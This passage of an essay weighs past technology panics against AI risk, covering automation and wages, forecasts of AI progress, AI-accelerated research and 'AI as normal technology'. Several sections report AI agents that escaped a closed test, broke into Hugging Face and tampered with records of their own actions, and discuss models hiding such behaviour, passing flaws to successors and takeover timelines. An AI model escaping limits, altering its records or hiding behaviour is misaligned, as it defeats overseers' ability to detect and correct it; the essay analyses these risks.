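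The best evidence of whether AI companies mean their warnings is what they do when caution hurts their business. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training after its agents broke into Hugging Face. But a company that slows down alone can expect its rivals to overtake it, so continuing to train does not prove that a company's warnings are insincere.

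### How large a harm

Most of the warnings in the seven cases were about a trade, a power cut or a plane crash. Only the nanorobot warning resembled the present fear of extinction from AI. Nobody has built that machine, so the case can't show what would happen if somebody did.

In his list of past panics for CSIS, Lewis names one more exception: nuclear weapons, which he calls the only technology ever built that could cause an existential catastrophe. He thinks the memory of that danger makes people imagine others. He may be right, but nuclear weapons also show that a technology can be capable of causing such a catastrophe, as people say, without having caused one. There are too few comparable cases to calculate a useful base rate for machines that might kill everyone.

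The philosopher Don Howard, in *Apocalyptomania*, makes the familiar objection that a large enough possible loss could justify forbidding any innovation. That objection works only if the chance of disaster is tiny, and smaller AI disasters would help show whether it is. Warnings of larger disasters will become more believable if the damage from AI accidents grows with each generation of models, and less believable if models improve greatly for several years while accidents stay small.

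Chan and colleagues describe a large harm that AI could do without disobeying anyone. Courts, elections and rival states limit what a government can do, partly because it needs many people to cooperate. A government or company whose AI could plan better than everyone else and do its officials' work would need far fewer people to cooperate. Chan and colleagues also expect rapid AI progress to bring useful inventions sooner, such as the atom-by-atom manufacturing that Drexler proposed. If that kind of manufacturing arrived, the old warning about nanorobots would matter again.

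### Leontief's horses

In the early 1980s Wassily Leontief compared human workers to the horses that engines had replaced. An observer in 1900 could have said that new technology had always left horses with plenty to do. Railways, for instance, needed them to carry goods to and from stations.

*Technological Progress Anxiety*, a 2015 Equitable Growth commentary, also compares workers to horses, in response to Mokyr and colleagues, who expect most people always to have useful tasks. The usual argument that customers' savings create new jobs applies equally well to horses, yet the number of horses collapsed because their work was no longer worth their feed and care.

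The commentary also explains why machines had put horses out of work but not people. Every earlier machine, from the potter's wheel to the assembly line, replaced muscles or fingers but needed a human brain to control it, so it created mental work for people. Norbert Wiener had expected cheap computers to take over that work in the 1960s. If AI can do so now, there may be little left that people can be paid to do.

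Economists reply with Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage. Suppose a machine is better than a person at two jobs.

| | Contracts written in an hour | or lessons taught in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | 100 | 20 |
| Person | 1 | 1 |

Teaching a lesson takes the machine as long as writing five contracts, but takes a person only as long as writing one. If there are too few machines to do everything, it makes sense for them to write contracts and for people to teach. The economics writer Noah Smith argued in 2024 that a shortage of computing power could keep people in well-paid work in this way, even if AI were better than them at every job.

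The reply shows that people would still have work, but not that the work would pay enough to live on. If customers don't mind who teaches them, nobody will pay a person more for a lesson than the machine would charge. So

highest hourly wage = price of a machine-hour ÷ 20.

| Price of a machine-hour | Most a person can earn by teaching for an hour |
|---|---|
| $400 | $20 |
| $40 | $2 |
| $4 | $0.20 |

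Wages therefore fall if machines can do every paid job and firms can keep adding machines cheaply. If chips or electricity stay scarce, an hour of machine work stays expensive and wages can hold up. The economic historian Gregory Clark has made the same point about horses. They could always have kept working at some wage, but it would not have paid for their feed.

Handloom weavers' pay collapsed, but their children could go into other trades. The comparison with horses is frightening because advanced AI might leave no other trades to go into. But people have advantages that horses lacked. They can own machines, vote to tax them, and choose a human teacher even at a higher price. People who own nothing would depend heavily on those votes.

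So far, AI has not done to people what engines did to horses. Hiring of young workers has fallen in some occupations exposed to AI, but total employment has not. Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, reports that Daron Acemoglu, who has doubted that AI will do much for productivity, now thinks it likely that AI will displace 10% of jobs within a decade. The economy has absorbed large job losses before, as when workers left American farms. Pay would be a better test of Leontief's comparison than the number of jobs. The comparison would look right if pay fell in occupations where AI could do every task, and fell further as AI became cheaper, and if people who left those occupations could find only other work that AI was about to take over.

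### When nobody can repair the mistake

Boeing redesigned MCAS after two crashes, and programmers repaired the date faults they had missed in 1999. Some AI researchers fear a failure that nobody would be able to repair afterwards. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had long expected AI to develop gradually and safely, said in September 2026 that he saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" in the very near term, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). In November he said that AIs might take over within 6 to 12 months, according to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*. That period has not yet ended, and because Christiano described a possibility, a 2027 without a takeover would count against his judgement but not refute it.

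Chan and colleagues explain that as AI takes over more of the research, people could have fewer chances to notice faults and could forget how to fix them. Bainbridge said much the same about plant operators in 1983, so the comparison with earlier automation holds well here. It breaks down when an AI helps to train its successor, since an autopilot does not design the next autopilot. A flawed AI could pass its flaw on this way, perhaps deliberately.

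Repairs may also be slower than the damage. AI could help people design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to make and inject each dose of vaccine. Chan and colleagues are less worried about this in computer security, where defenders can use AI to work as fast as attackers.

The difference from earlier cases is real but easy to exaggerate. Society recovered from those cases, but repairs came too late for the passengers on the first 737 MAX that crashed and the weavers who died poor. OpenAI also managed to stop its agents in July 2026, though only after they had reached other companies' systems. Researchers could measure whether correction is getting harder by recording how long each AI failure goes unnoticed and how long it then takes to stop. Chan and colleagues want companies to report such incidents to governments and outside auditors. Until companies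 do, outsiders can't tell whether those times are getting longer or shorter.

### Machines that get around obstacles

A power loom that ruined a piece of cloth could not hide the damage. Among the older machines, MCAS came closest to resisting its operators, because it kept pushing the nose down while the pilots pulled it up, but it was following a fixed rule. It could not predict that a crew would cut the power to its motor, and it did nothing to prevent them. The nanorobots Drexler described would have copied themselves without making plans.

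The agents that attacked Hugging Face got out of a closed test and, as Chan and colleagues note, also tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. A machine that alters its own records is harder for people to correct. None of the seven cases had anything like this before 2026.

Sceptics often attack a weaker version of the argument that AI is dangerous. Lewis describes a fear that AI will "awaken" and take over, and Howard describes machines that decide to treat people as pets. The danger Norbert Wiener warned of in 1960 requires only a badly chosen goal and a machine skilled enough to pursue it, whether or not the machine awakens or feels contempt for humans. Lewis also wrote that researchers were divided over whether AI would ever be capable of the planning and subterfuge needed to threaten humanity. AI agents have since shown some planning and subterfuge, though nowhere near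 the scale that would require.

Howard's better argument is that companies build specialised AI because customers pay for it. When he wrote this, in reply to a 2017 speech by Elon Musk, it fairly described products such as translation software. It no longer describes companies whose models write prose, prove theorems and attack computers, and which openly aim to automate their own research. Drexler's version, in which many limited services replace a single agent, is harder to dismiss because it concerns what companies could build.

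The strongest reason for doubt is that the July agents were taking a hacking test with some safeguards off. The important questions are how often agents evade limits during ordinary work, and whether training stops this or teaches them to hide it. If the behaviour disappears once developers stop rewarding success regardless of how it is achieved, it is an engineering fault like many others. Earlier machines will be a poor guide to AI if the behaviour persists or becomes harder to detect in more capable models. Chan and colleagues say that recent models have already become harder to oversee.

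### Is the machine late again?

Factories without employees, driverless lorries and nanorobots did not arrive by the dates predicted for them. Recent AI has mostly arrived earlier than forecast, so that record would have been a poor guide to it. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
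|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
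| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Large effects on employment or national income | None yet (most forecasters) | None yet |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's but still far too low. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months usually took six to 18 months. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one, though mathematicians have not finished checking the proof.

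Todd has argued since early 2025 that human-level AI might come by 2030, so he is not a neutral judge. Much of his evidence also comes from tests with clear right answers, while real work is messier. METR tries to measure something closer to real work with its time horizon. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. In December 2025, METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the horizon was only 27 minutes at an 80% success rate. The longer figure was also uncertain, with an upper limit above 20 hours, which METR attributed to a shortage of test data.

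Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks such figures are badly misleading about real work. He used data that OpenAI and Google released about tasks their staff gave to AI. At an 80% success rate, AI could handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after Naam's adjustments, 16 minutes at OpenAI. For OpenAI, extrapolating from METR's tests gives 33 times that length.

Part of the gap comes from how people measure task length. METR's times are those of a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist who knows the project may need only a tenth as long. Adjusting for that would still leave a gap of about a factor of three. Staff may also give AI harder tasks as it improves, which would hide some of the progress. But Naam finds that the gap widened between June and October 2026, and if it keeps widening, the most alarming dates will probably prove too early.

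### AI that speeds up AI research

The dates in the most urgent warnings depend on AI accelerating its own development. Chan and colleagues estimate that, once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, a leading company's computers could do the work of at least millions of such researchers. But discoveries get harder to make, which could offset the added research effort. Chan and colleagues express the balance between these two effects as a number, r, roughly how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles when total research effort doubles.

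Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, so that software twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers. After one doubling of total effort, there are 2^r times as many researchers. The next doubling takes twice as much work, so compared with the last one it lasts

2 ÷ 2^r = 2^(1 − r)

times as long. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before, and progress gradually fades. If r is 1.2, each takes 13% less time, and progress accelerates. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed that high and nothing else got in the way, AI would be improving ten times as fast within about a year and a half. A year's progress at today's pace would then take five weeks.

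Runaway growth might not happen, because experiments need computers, some tasks may resist automation, and training a leading model can take three months or more. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that such growth is harder to reach than recent economic models suggest, partly because each round of AI improvement takes time. Chan and colleagues describe the evidence as preliminary and partly mixed. To estimate r properly, researchers need to know how companies divide their spending between staff, experiments and AI that does research, but companies mostly keep this secret.

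The best outside look so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR thought AI had caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80% of it. If so, AI alone had raised the pace to

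1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7

times the old rate. Human researchers still directed the work. Staff who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, so either they were exaggerating or most of their extra output did not speed up the whole.

Readers can't fully check this estimate because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Naam also cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, at least, was not the cause.

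Forecasters have repeatedly changed their dates in response to such evidence. The AI Futures Project is a small group that became known in April 2025 for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within about two years. That December, the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. By spring, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), its forecasters had moved the date earlier again, in one member's case from late 2029 to mid-2028. After METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that an AI better than any human team at AI research would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of so much acceleration by November. It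 is good that they revise their forecasts, but dates that move by years within months deserve little confidence.

Other forecasters still expect advanced AI to take decades. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts when AI would beat the top tenth of professionals at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times the cost of a human. Lee (2026) reports in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be scored?") that their median answer was 2050. Respondents to such surveys have recently underestimated how quickly AI would improve, so 2050 may be too late. But the question sets a demanding standard, and doing well on a test falls far short of doing most of the world's office work. Lee contrasts this question with the investor Nathan Benaich's forecast, "AGI 2027", which doesn't define artificial general intelligence and so can't be scored fairly.

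All of this evidence is about what AI can do, so it weakens the argument that AI will fail to arrive, as the automatic factory did, but it can't show that AI will do the damage people fear. METR assessed capability and danger separately in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It thought that Anthropic's models of July 2026 had plausibly passed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, but agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

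### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who correctly doubted that deepfakes would decide the 2024 elections, made the fullest case that AI will follow the pattern of earlier technologies. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" argues that people will adopt AI only as fast as organisations can change, even if the software improves faster. The essay also counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the label doesn't imply that AI is unimportant.

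"AI as Normal Technology" separates the invention of a method, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products. A laboratory may improve its models every month, but a hospital still has to test a tool, train its staff, satisfy regulators and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Factory owners took about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors, because they first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. On this view, large economic effects will take decades, which leaves time for people to move into new work, much of it supervising AI.

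At the end of 2025 people used AI for under 6% of work tasks, even though models could already do impressive things on tests. The same gap between ability and use kept radiologists employed. But AI companies have adopted AI much faster. Anthropic says that AI wrote more than 80% of its approved code by May 2026, up from a few per cent at the start of 2025. If AI research is the work that matters most to the danger, slow adoption in hospitals won't delay it much.

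Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to withhold power from unreliable systems. An AI would have to prove itself in unimportant jobs before anyone trusted it with important ones, and owners can limit its access, monitor it and switch it off. Careful organisations do behave this way, but the July agents entered Hugging Face without anyone's permission. Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. AI's success in the charity experiment counts slightly against this prediction, though participants were giving away only pennies.

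Their view would be hard to defend if employers outside the technology industry reorganised their work around AI within a few years, or if AI gained real power without anyone choosing to give it. It would gain support if models kept improving while the share of work done with AI rose only slowly. Todd expects that share to reach 12% by 2027, so people can soon begin to check how fast it is rising. Slow adoption would be much more reassuring about jobs than about loss of control, because an agent that escapes from a test can act whether or not anyone has adopted it.
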